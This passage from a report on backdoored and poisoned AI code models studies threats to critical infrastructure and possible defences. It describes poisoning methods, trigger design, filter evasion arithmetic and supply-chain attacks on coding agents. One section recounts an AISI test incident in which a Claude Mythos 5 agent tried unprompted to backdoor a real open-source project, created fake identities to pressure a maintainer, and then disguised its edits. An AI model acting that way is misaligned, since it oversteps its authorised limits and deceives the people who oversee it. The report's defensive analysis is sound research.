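r=b+\tau(a-b)
$$

If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, the share of answers with vulnerable code, $r$, is 19.07% instead of 19%. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability would take about 2.4 million answers, roughly 80 times as many as CrowdStrike collected from R1. The tester would also have to know exactly how often a clean version of the model writes vulnerable code, and usually no clean version exists.

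Published tests have looked where testers already expected to find something. CrowdStrike noted that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. Someone planting a backdoor could instead choose a condition that no outsider would think of, such as a particular supplier's name or the layout of one company's files. A negative result rules out only large effects in the models, tasks and conditions tested.

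Customers have an advantage over general testers because a backdoor aimed at a particular company, such as a water company, needs a trigger that appears in that company's work. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it instead of relying on general benchmarks. The water company could give the model real requests, repeat them with its name, locations and equipment replaced by neutral terms, and compare the security of the code it writes in each case. This could expose a trigger based on the customer's identity, but it would miss one that depends on a future date or on a phrase the attacker adds to the company's files after the test.

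## Recorded attacks on coding tools and the path to critical infrastructure

Nobody has publicly confirmed a secretly backdoored code model, but in recent years attackers have tampered with many other things that programmers trust, including a small compression library, an extension for an AI coding agent, and the settings that such an agent reads when it starts. To damage a power station or a water plant, flawed code would also have to get through suppliers, updates and control networks.

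### XZ Utils

XZ Utils, a free set of tools for compressing files, comes with most versions of Linux. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. Other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control, and he gradually gave Jia Tan the power to publish new versions. In February 2024, after more than two years of ordinary work, Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name.

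The real target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to distant machines. On some Linux systems OpenSSH indirectly loads XZ's compression library, so malicious code in the library could interfere with logins. The backdoor let anyone with a secret key run commands on the machine. Like the signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described, it could not be used by an investigator who had the code but not the key. Jia Tan had hidden most of it in files that looked like test data. The step that activated it was only in the packaged release, so someone who read the public repository would have missed it.

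Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor in late March 2024. He was measuring the database's speed on a test version of Debian Linux when he noticed that logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He also remembered some odd error messages from a few weeks earlier. He traced both to XZ and published a warning on 29 March. Test versions of several Linux systems already included the backdoor, but it had not reached the stable versions that most servers run.

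Luck played a large part in the discovery. Freund wasn't looking for malicious code, and the half-second login delay he noticed was the attacker's mistake. A more efficient backdoor might have gone unnoticed until the stable versions included it. Freund's skill and persistence also mattered, since most people would have missed or ignored the delay.

A backdoored code assistant would not be detected this way, because a program with a fixed encryption key runs as fast as one with a secure key, and an assistant takes no longer to write it.

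### The tampered Claude Code extension

Programmers can add extensions to Cursor's editor from an online marketplace, including one that runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace distributed a malicious copy of this extension for about 11 hours. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, at most 5,000 users were affected.

According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attack began with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. The attacker then got another credential from data exposed from Cursor's internal system. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, quotes Cursor's explanation that the attacker used this second credential to place the malicious copies directly on the cache that supplied the marketplace. The attacker therefore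 didn't need to break into Anthropic to distribute software under Anthropic's name.

The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the copy ran 66 lines of malicious code before the genuine extension started. The code added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in remotely, and sent out details of the machine, including the names of settings that probably held passwords. The attacker could not have logged in to most Windows and macOS machines, because remote login also required administrator rights that the extension lacked there. Researchers saw no further malware, but programmers could have received the malicious copy through an automatic update.

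The attacker compromised the software around the model but did not change the model's weights. An intruder who controls a programmer's machine may still be able to change the code on it and publish it under the programmer's name. This could put a flaw into a product without anyone training a model to write it.

### Altered settings at cryptocurrency firms

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers hackers' use of AI and includes a case that Google links to North Korea. KIberblick's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026), a German article about the report, says the hackers in that case attacked cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe. They posed as recruiters and sent people to fake meeting pages, which told them to run a script to fix a supposed problem with the meeting.

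The hackers then got into the firms' internal code repositories and changed a settings file for Claude Code. When a programmer downloaded the project and started Claude Code in it, the new settings installed a backdoor on the programmer's machine. The hackers named their access tokens after Microsoft Copilot, another AI assistant, so the tokens would look routine.

The hackers compromised a project's settings file. Starting the assistant in that project set off the attack, much as a trigger sets off a backdoor, but the attack was in the file rather than in the model's weights. It would presumably have worked equally well with any other model behind the assistant, and none of the methods for scanning a model's weights would have found it.

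Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), who work on security at Google, explain that project files, written instructions, settings and extensions can all affect what a coding agent trusts and runs. A settings file used to be fairly harmless, but for an agent it can work like a program.

Ordinary criminals attack these tools too. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) describes a group that published compromised versions of open-source packages, which passed automated trust checks. The group also hid malware in the folders that AI assistants use for their own files, and sold stolen AI credentials to other criminals. Banerjee and Aarne left criminals out of their list of likely attackers because tampering with a model would not be profitable enough, but tampering with the software around it evidently is.

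### An agent that attacked a real project

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to put malicious code into someone else's software without being told to, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026). This happened during a test of hacking ability in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' maximum capability.

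On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It had researched the people who ran the project and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, which would have compromised the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded its installers, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

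Nobody had planted a trigger in Mythos 5, and the attempt did not compromise the model or, in the end, the project. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agent's persistence with a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe no solution existed within the intended limits. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent acted similarly in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI could not say when the agent knew it was acting on the real internet, or to what extent it thought the situation was fictional.

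AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Mythos 5, apparently in nine of its 43 runs. This rate is a poor estimate of how often such actions would happen elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation.

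The attempt resembled the XZ attack, in which invented people also pressured a maintainer. But Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust, while the agents were active for only four days. Their haste may have made them easier to catch. AI could still make a slow campaign easier to run, since years of someone's work must have been most of what the XZ attack required.

AISI says human judgement prevented the worst outcomes, in several cases narrowly. Other projects may have less of this protection. People had reviewed only about 16% of the AI-written changes in the sample that Duma and colleagues studied.

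### How code reaches physical equipment

Computers that monitor or control physical equipment are called operational technology. In a water plant, programmable logic controllers control the pumps directly. They are small, rugged computers that repeat a short program many times a second. A typical program reads a tank's level, compares it with a limit, and starts or stops a pump. Operators watch the process on control-room screens. Engineers write the controller programs and load them from an engineering workstation, which is often an ordinary Windows computer.

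Much of the code in such a plant comes from outside suppliers, and one supplier's mistake or sabotage can affect many plants at once. In 2014, security companies described an espionage campaign, Dragonfly, that had replaced the installers on three industrial suppliers' websites with infected copies, which customers then installed. If a supplier's programmers used a backdoored assistant, the flaws it inserted would reach customers the same way, inside genuine products.

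Suppliers in turn use code from other companies. In 2020, the security company JSOF found 19 vulnerabilities in a small networking library made by Treck. Hundreds of millions of devices contained the library, including industrial equipment from Schneider Electric and Rockwell Automation. Many owners couldn't easily find out whether their equipment was affected, because the library was several steps back in the supply chain. An AI code assistant could cause a similar problem by writing a vulnerable library that industrial suppliers later adopted, even if it never wrote any industrial software.

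An update can add a backdoor to software that was clean when a plant installed it. In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, Russian intelligence added a backdoor to a network management program while the company's build system was compiling it. The backdoor was not in the company's stored source code, much as in Thompson's example. Up to 18,000 customers installed the infected updates, but the attackers exploited only a small fraction of those customers.

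An engineering workstation gives an attacker a more direct route to the equipment. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, infected the Siemens software that engineers at an Iranian uranium plant used to program their controllers. It damaged the centrifuges by changing the programs that set their speed, and it showed operators normal readings while it did so. A tampered extension like the one in Cursor's marketplace could expose a workstation in a similar way if an engineer installed it there.

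A compromised assistant could reach critical infrastructure most directly by writing the programs that run industrial controllers. Siemens sells an assistant that drafts such programs for engineers. These programs are often short enough for an engineer to read in full, which should make an obvious flaw easier to find than in a large application. But a program with a missing limit or a wrong delay can look reasonable to anyone who doesn't know how the physical process behaves.

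### How much of the code AI writes

Banerjee and Aarne report that AI generates 25–30% of new code at major technology companies, based on statements by the chief executives of Google and Microsoft in October 2024 and April 2025. Those statements are old for such a fast-moving field, so the figure is probably too low by now. The two companies may also count AI-written code differently. Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, said that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025, but he is not a typical programmer.

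No comparable public figure exists for power, water or transport systems, or for their suppliers' products. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, but this covers all uses, not just programming. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran found no sign that naming an infrastructure sector makes a model's code less secure, but this does not show how much code the sector gets from AI.

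The share of code written by AI is probably lower in controllers than at technology companies. Controller programs use specialised languages, and suppliers of safety equipment must document and test their changes under formal standards. Other software at a utility, such as billing systems and customer websites, is much like software anywhere else, so AI could write much of it even if it wrote no controller code.

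### What limits the damage

A flaw in a utility's billing system doesn't by itself give anyone control of a turbine. Many operators separate the office network from the control network and allow only a few monitored connections between them, as official guidance recommends. This makes a vulnerability in a controller hard to reach from the internet. The separation is seldom complete, because suppliers need remote access for maintenance and engineers carry laptops and memory sticks between the networks. Stuxnet probably crossed into the Iranian plant on a memory stick.

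An attack on the office network can also interrupt a service without reaching the control network. In May 2021, criminals encrypted computers on the business side of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed closed for several days.

Mechanical safety devices work even when the control software is wrong. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure in a pipe gets too high, whatever the controller commands, and other devices can stop a turbine that spins too fast. But many plants now use a second set of computers, called safety controllers, for part of this job. In 2017, attackers loaded malicious code, later called Triton, onto the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. A fault in the attack made the controllers shut the plant down, which led to the discovery of the malware,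 much as the attackers' own error helped expose the XZ backdoor.

People can sometimes run equipment by hand. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews restored it within hours, largely by driving to substations and closing the breakers themselves. This requires staff who know how and equipment that still has manual controls.

Slow updates also help at first. A plant may install new controller software only during a planned shutdown, perhaps once a year, so a flaw that the supplier discovers before then may never reach the plant. But once the flawed version is in use, the repair has to wait for another shutdown.

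### Long lives, shared suppliers and hidden intruders

Industrial equipment often runs for 15 years or more, so a vulnerability that an assistant introduces today could remain in a substation long after the model is retired. By then the supplier may no longer support the product, and investigators may struggle to determine whether a model wrote the code and, if so, which one.

Shared suppliers make it more likely that many plants fail together. Suppose that each of three utilities has a 1% chance of a serious software failure in a given month. If the causes are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same month is

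$$
0.01^3=0.000001
$$

or one in a million. If the only possible cause is a vulnerability in a component that all three use, and it affects them all equally, the chance is 1 in 100. Neighbouring utilities that would normally help one another could then all need help at once. The 1% is an assumption, and real cases fall between these extremes because plants configure and protect the same product differently.

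Some attackers may already have access to critical infrastructure. In February 2024, agencies from the United States and its allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In some cases it had kept access for at least five years. The US agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt operational technology in a crisis, partly because its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying. The security company Dragos later reported that the same group had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts.

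Volt Typhoon typically entered through weaknesses in routers, firewalls and similar devices, then used stolen accounts and administrative tools already on the machines. It did not need a backdoored model or even planted vulnerabilities. A state with methods this effective has less reason to attempt something as uncertain as poisoning a model. But an intruder already inside could reach vulnerabilities that network separation would otherwise keep out of reach. A backdoored assistant could therefore be most useful to an attacker who already has access.

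### The scenario of one subverted model

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a hypothetical scenario set in late 2028, when AI writes roughly 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of engineers at a leading AI company and learn how its data filters work. They then flood public code repositories with poisoned material that will pass the filters. The company's next coding agent inserts subtle bugs into software it recognises as American. China uses these bugs to break into banks, military systems and infrastructure, and the company takes nine months to discover what has happened.

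The 95% figure is a forecast that Banerjee and Aarne base on Cherny's statement about his own code. That is weak evidence, although the trend at technology companies makes such a high figure plausible. Banerjee and Aarne also assume that a handful of agents write most of this code. If so, one subverted model could reach a large part of the economy, but nobody has published how much infrastructure suppliers depend on any one model.

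The evidence is strongest for the theft of an engineer's credentials. The fake recruiters at the cryptocurrency firms used similar deception, and the attack on Cursor showed how one stolen key can lead to another at a company that trains its own coding model. Coker reports that spies and extortionists were increasingly trying to steal AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026. Stealing a model is different from changing its training, but it may require much of the same access.

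The evidence for the poisoning itself is much weaker. Knowing the filters would help the attackers get their material into the company's training data, but Banerjee and Aarne themselves call poisoning from outside a "spray and pray" operation. They cite work by Bowen and colleagues on 24 models, in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller models did. Neither this study nor the work of Souly and colleagues shows that public text can teach a commercial model to write subtle bugs only in American code.

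The attackers also want the backdoor to be both widespread and hard to notice, and these aims conflict. A trigger as broad as American software would come up constantly, including in the developer's own tests. Suppose that the model normally writes insecure code in 40% of cases, about the rate Kadam measured for leading agents, and that the backdoor raises this to 45% for American projects. The number of answers a tester needs for each kind of project, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is about

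$$
n\approx\frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
$$

With $p_1=0.40$ and $p_2=0.45$, this comes to about 1,500, far fewer than the 30,250 prompts that CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1. The tester would have to think of comparing American projects with others and be able to recognise the flaws. Recognising the flaws is harder, because the bugs in the scenario include race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of events and often escape automatic tools.

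Banerjee and Aarne suggest a narrower trigger in case the broad one fires too often. Chinese agents working at target companies could insert a secret phrase into selected files. Testers would almost certainly never guess the phrase, but the attackers would need an agent inside each target. They would lose the plan's main advantage, which was that subverting a single model avoided separate work for each victim.

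The attackers would also have to find the bugs. They would know what kinds to look for but not where the model had put them, and most of the code would be private. In the scenario, China then gains unrestricted administrative access to industrial control systems, among much else. This is the least supported step, because new code may take longer than nine months to reach a controller, and even then an attacker would have to get past separate networks and physical protection. Banks and online services update their software much faster, so they would probably be exposed sooner.

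In the scenario's last stage, the government and private companies rewrite years of infrastructure because they can no longer tell safe code from poisoned code, even though the compromised agent had been in use for only nine months. Companies that had kept older versions and recorded the agent's changes could restore code from before its release or check only those changes. Restoring the older code would lose months of work and bring back some vulnerabilities that had since been fixed. A company without such records might have to treat everything it had changed in those nine months as suspect.

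## Proposals for protecting the model and its training

A company with good records can limit the damage from a compromised model, but avoiding one is better. Several proposed safeguards apply earlier, while a developer is gathering data, training the model and delivering the weights. Companies already use some of them, researchers have tested others in experiments, and a few are supported only by argument.

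### Signed weights

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a model's hashes with a digital signature, and a customer can recalculate and compare them before loading the model.

NVIDIA already signs models just before adding them to its public catalogue. One signature covers a list of hashes for all the model's files, so an attacker can't quietly replace one. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the shared format for these signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) also worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, on a prototype that signs models automatically as their authors upload them.

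According to Google (2025), a signature lets users verify that an application is running exactly the model its developers created. This check detects whether an attacker has swapped the weights in storage or on a download site. It does not protect against poisoned training data, because the developer would unknowingly sign the poisoned weights. It also does not protect against a dishonest developer, who can sign a backdoored model.

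Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep checking hashes while a model is in use, ideally through a hardware-protected channel. They point out that an attacker could also swap the model's background instructions for a version containing a trigger, which a hash of the weights would not reveal. During training there is no fixed hash to check against, because the weights keep changing. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that some models exceed a terabyte and that every later change requires a new hash and signature.

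Compression is one such alteration. People who run models on their own computers often use a copy that stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. Someone other than the developer usually makes that copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of such copies on Hugging Face, a public model library. Of the 198 that contained a model file in the relevant format, none recorded enough detail for an outsider to repeat the compression and compare the results.

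This gap looks easy to close. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the 4-bit files in four of the collections and could not reproduce any of them from the published details. Once they worked out two missing settings, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every machine they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Exact matches matter because approximate checks leave room for tampering. In their tests, changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass as normal variation between machines, and one targeted edit escaped the statistical checks.

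### Records and approvals

Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording where each piece of training data came from, when the developer collected it, and every filter or change applied to it. For synthetic data, the record should name the model that generated it, since a model can pass hidden traits to a related model that trains on its output. Developers would keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite, with copies in several places. At least two people would have to approve any change to the data or filters and any release of a model. Sharif has drafted a proposed internet standard for signed records that would cover training data, weights and even individual outputs.

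Shared approval is familiar from ordinary software security, and the XZ attack showed the danger of letting one trusted person publish a release. With shared approval, an insider would need an accomplice or a way round the controls. Records of the data's source and date could help investigators find out after an attack which models had trained on the bad data, but they would not make a poisoned web page safe to train on. The case for applying these measures to model training rests on argument, since Banerjee and Aarne cite no experiment in which the measures stopped a poisoning attempt.

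Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these measures slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them. They suggest dividing the work on data filters so that few insiders know the whole system, but warn that this could make the filters worse and concentrate power in those who do.

Keeping a copy of the model from every training step is also expensive. At two bytes per weight, one copy of Kimi K2.5 takes up about 2 terabytes. If its training had about 81,000 steps, as a much smaller model's did, the copies would fill about 168 petabytes, not counting the other information an auditor needs. Saving every hundredth step would cut this to 1.7 petabytes, but an auditor would then have to recalculate the steps in between.

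### Training that an outsider can repeat

Recalculating a step is harder than it sounds, because the same data and instructions normally produce slightly different weights on different machines. Computers round most results, so the order of a sum can change the answer. With three significant digits, for example,

$$
(1.00+0.004)+0.004=1.00,\qquad 1.00+(0.004+0.004)=1.01
$$

A graphics processor splits a long sum into thousands of parts, and different processors combine the parts in different orders, which changes the rounding. They may also generate different random numbers from the same starting value. An auditor who repeats the training and gets different weights can't tell whether the cause is hardware differences or tampering.

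In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 1.6 billion weights whose training can be checked by anyone. Any step can be repeated on an ordinary computer and the result compared bit for bit, because software from their company, Gensyn, fixes the order of every sum, the random numbers and the sequence of training data. Repeating the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps.

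The method works, but training was about five times slower than with standard software, so a run that normally costs $100 million would cost about $500 million. Gensyn's model also scored lower on benchmarks than a comparable open model, which was trained on about ten times as much text. A commercial developer would also object to sharing its training data, which outsiders need to repeat the training.

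The audit shows that the declared data and instructions produced the model. It would expose a developer who secretly added poisoned examples, but not one who included them in the declared data.

Auditors who can't check everything can check a random sample of steps. If $k$ of $N$ steps involved tampering and the auditor checks $s$ of them, the chance of checking at least one bad step is

$$
1-\binom{N-k}{s}\bigg/\binom{N}{s}
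$$

To detect tampering, an auditor has to repeat a training step where it happened, because later steps can be correct calculations from weights that are already corrupt. Open-1B's training had 80,957 steps. If 100 of those steps had been tampered with, auditors would need to check about 1,840 steps for a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one had been, they would need to check about 72,900 for the same chance.

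*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tries to choose the steps more cleverly. It is designed for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company must seal its training records before it learns which steps the auditor will check, and the auditor concentrates on steps with unusual measurements. Compared with purely random checks, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests involving altered training settings, but increased it by 38% when the cheating consisted of skipped updates, which looked normal. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using knowledge of where the cheating was, which a real auditor wouldn't have. They also exclude harmful data that the company declared in advance.

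Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace repeated training and keep the data private. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proving every training step of a large language model as impractical with current techniques. It instead offers a proof that the finished model meets a stated objective on data the auditor chooses. A backdoored model could pass this test if the auditor's data lacked the trigger.

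### The arithmetic of filtering

A developer can try to remove poisoned material before training. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a filter would have to be extraordinarily accurate. They start from the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and take the average length as 1,150 tokens, or about 287,500 tokens in all. If a filter catches a share $t$ of the poison, the amount an attacker has to place in the unfiltered data is

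$$
\frac{287{,}500}{1-t}\text{ tokens}
$$

Their example is a model with 5 trillion weights. By a common rule of thumb, it would train on 20 tokens per weight, or 100 trillion tokens.

| Share of poison caught | Poisoned documents needed | Share of the 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.00029% |
| 99.99% | 2,500,000 | 0.0029% |

A filter that catches 99.9% of the poison therefore still fails if poison makes up 0.00029% of the data. Banerjee and Aarne give the first two rows, and the last follows from the same formula.

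The calculation holds only if the result from small models also applies to large ones. The model in the example is nearly 400 times bigger than any that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch, and their backdoor only made models produce gibberish. If a code backdoor needed 100 times as many documents, the attacker would have to plant 25 million, or about 0.03% of the data, to get enough past a filter that removes 99.9% of them. That would be a much larger operation, though a state could perhaps manage it.

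Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge assuming that the filter removes no good data. If a more realistic filter wrongly removed 1% of clean text, the developer would lose a trillion useful tokens, and poison would make up only about one in every 3,500 tokens removed. The roughly 250,000 malicious documents it rejected would be hard to pick out from the false alarms, whereas if the filter rejected nothing else, they would be an obvious warning of an attack.

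A single catch rate is a simplification, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can write material to pass it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filters secret and to test them with planted samples. If a filter caught all 3,000 planted samples, the developer could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 0.1% of similar material, but the test would show little about other kinds of poison. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Draganov and colleagues in which poisoned data escaped detection even when the defender knew exactly what the attack was meant to do.

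### Tests on poisoned code datasets

Experiments on code suggest that real filters fall short of 99.9%. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) reports a detector with 90% to 95% accuracy against four poisoning techniques. If a filter caught 95% of the poison, the attacker in the earlier calculation would need 5,000 documents.

An older method, called spectral signatures, looks for training examples that a model represents unusually. Let $R(x)$ be the list of numbers with which the model represents an example $x$, let $\bar R$ be the average over all examples, and let $v$ be the direction in which the examples vary most. The suspicion score is

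$$
\tau(x)=\big((R(x)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2
$$

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the model again. Some versions use several directions instead of one.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signature detection on models that summarise code. The backdoors made the models output a fixed, false summary. The triggers were fixed snippets of inactive code, randomly varied snippets, or changes adapted to the surrounding program. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. When 1% of the data was poisoned, the defence's usual settings eliminated all three backdoors. The table shows the attack success rates that remained at higher levels of poisoning.

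| Trigger | Data poisoned | Usual settings | Best settings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same snippet | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Same snippet | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Varied snippets | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Varied snippets | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adapted to the program | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to the program | 10% | 39% | 14% |

The researchers could identify the best settings because they had planted the backdoors themselves and could measure how much of them remained. No setting worked in every case, and the best one depended partly on how much of the data was poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't know. The good results at 1% did not fully carry over to the newer Qwen2.5-Coder model, where the backdoor with the unchanging snippet still worked every time.

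Le and colleagues also found that the share of poison a filter removed was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survived, and that the purity of the remaining data was a much better one. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a filter can remove nearly all the poison and still leave enough for a backdoor.

Poisoned examples are harder to find when they contain no added snippet or phrase. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) paired ordinary programming requests with working but insecure solutions. Models trained on these examples learn to write insecure code for similar requests. Spectral signatures and a related method failed to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Static analysis missed some insecure code and flagged some safe code.

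The experiments used small models, but the difficulty with static analysis doesn't depend on model size. Developers do have the advantage of not needing to work out why an example is insecure, because removing insecure code improves the training data whether a saboteur or a careless programmer wrote it.

### Defences while the model writes

A defence can also act while the model generates its answer. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for Verilog, a language engineers use to describe computer chips. Flaws in chips are especially serious because a manufacturer can't patch a circuit after making it.

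Yang and colleagues expect attackers to hide triggers in parts of a request that don't affect what the circuit does, such as a remark about style or quality. A small second model strips the request down to its functional requirements. The main model then scores every possible next token twice, once with the full request and once with the stripped version, and the defence combines the scores:

$$
\ell=\ell_{\text{stripped}}+e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}}-\ell_{\text{stripped}})
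$$

Here $D$ measures how much the two sets of scores differ, and $\beta$ sets how strict the defence is. If the scores are nearly the same, $D$ is close to zero and the full request has almost its normal influence. If they differ greatly, the stripped request determines the output.

In tests on three models with about 7 billion weights each, the new defence cut the average attack success rate from about 89% to under 3%. A simpler defence, asking GPT-5 to paraphrase each request, left the rate at about 24% on the larger of the two task sets. The new defence did not reduce the share of designs that worked. It roughly doubles the computation for each token, although Yang and colleagues offset some of the increase by reusing shared work.

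These results depend on the trigger being outside the functional requirements. Yang and colleagues accept that an attacker who knew about the defence might disguise a trigger as a real requirement. When they removed the written description and kept only the circuit's name and connections, no backdoor worked, but the share of correct designs fell from 46% to 17%. The defence's stripping is also imperfect. Two engineers judged it complete for 80 of 100 sample requests, partial for 17 and a failure for three.

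A code assistant for a water company would be harder to protect this way. It reads whole projects as well as short requests, and a trigger could be the name of a pump, which nobody could remove because the program has to control that pump. The planted flaw in these tests was also the same short addition every time, so the results may not hold for flaws that vary between programs. The defence has to run inside the system that generates the code, so customers of an online assistant would depend on its supplier to install it.

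Another way of changing how models choose their words often worsened the problem it was meant to reduce. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested defences against a different problem, in which models recommend software packages that don't exist. A method that compares scores from different layers of a model increased these recommendations in 24 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. Defences that change how a model chooses its words therefore need testing on each model before anyone relies on them.

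### Two plans for government action

Both main US policy plans would have official teams attack AI companies to find weaknesses. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and infrastructure. It showed how weak the defences were and helped lead to what is now US Cyber Command.

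*Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono's 2025 brief for IFP, proposes a new AI Security Office with $250 million for a pilot. Attack teams would try to slip harmless, detectable poison into training data and break into AI companies' systems. Defence teams would try to stop the poisoning and advise the companies on security. The office would award 14 contracts of $10 million for this work and three of $15 million for secure computing facilities, a total of $185 million. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a programme costing billions.

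Banerjee and Aarne propose working mostly through existing agencies. Intelligence agencies would test the companies' infrastructure, and private specialists would try to poison models. NIST would write voluntary security frameworks with three levels, the highest of which would protect against states able to spend up to $1 billion on an operation. A centre under the Department of Homeland Security would let AI companies and security agencies share information about attacks, with legal protection so that companies could share it without breaking competition law. Government research agencies would fund work on detecting subverted models, securing infrastructure and controlling models that nobody fully trusts.

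The plans differ in how realistic the poisoning would be. Miyazono wants the attack teams to demonstrate it on released models by day 180. The contracts would start on day 60, leaving four months for a developer to collect the material, train on it and release the result. Four months might be enough for fine-tuning but looks very short for a new pre-training run. Banerjee and Aarne would use separate test systems, because poisoning a real training run could ruin a model worth millions. They admit that this may not be realistic enough and that they are unsure how to test poisoning in pre-training at all.

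Both plans rest on argument and historical analogy. Exercises would reveal weaknesses in the companies that took part, but would not show that their existing models were free of backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne propose starting with one or two volunteer companies, but companies with poor security might be the least willing to join. After two years, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

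The exercises could still show whether an outsider can make a commercial model write flawed code by planting text in public sources, which published research has not settled. Both plans would classify at least some of the findings, which would keep useful details from attackers but also from the utilities and suppliers that have to decide which assistant to trust.

### What governments have adopted

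The US government has taken up parts of this agenda. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on interpretability and controlling AI systems, and for an information-sharing centre. Banerjee and Aarne object that the centre would serve infrastructure operators that use AI but leave out the companies that develop it. The defence authorisation act signed in December 2025 directed the Department of Defense to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as data poisoning.

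The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires protection against data poisoning, where appropriate, in systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that acts as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. An assistant that only helps a supplier write software would probably fall outside that definition, even if the software later controlled a pump.

Rules on which models public bodies may use have mostly been based on the model's origin. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in February 2025. The US defence act ordered the Department of Defense to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems, with some exceptions. Such bans are easy to state and reduce exposure to a supplier that a foreign government might pressure. They require no evidence about how a model was trained, and they would not have helped in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario,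 where the poisoned model was American.

The seller's nationality can also be misleading. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, is an American product built on a Chinese model. A public body that wants to exclude Chinese models would need to know where the weights in each product it buys came from, so even a simple ban depends on the records that signing and provenance schemes are meant to supply.

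## Proposals for checking the code before it is used

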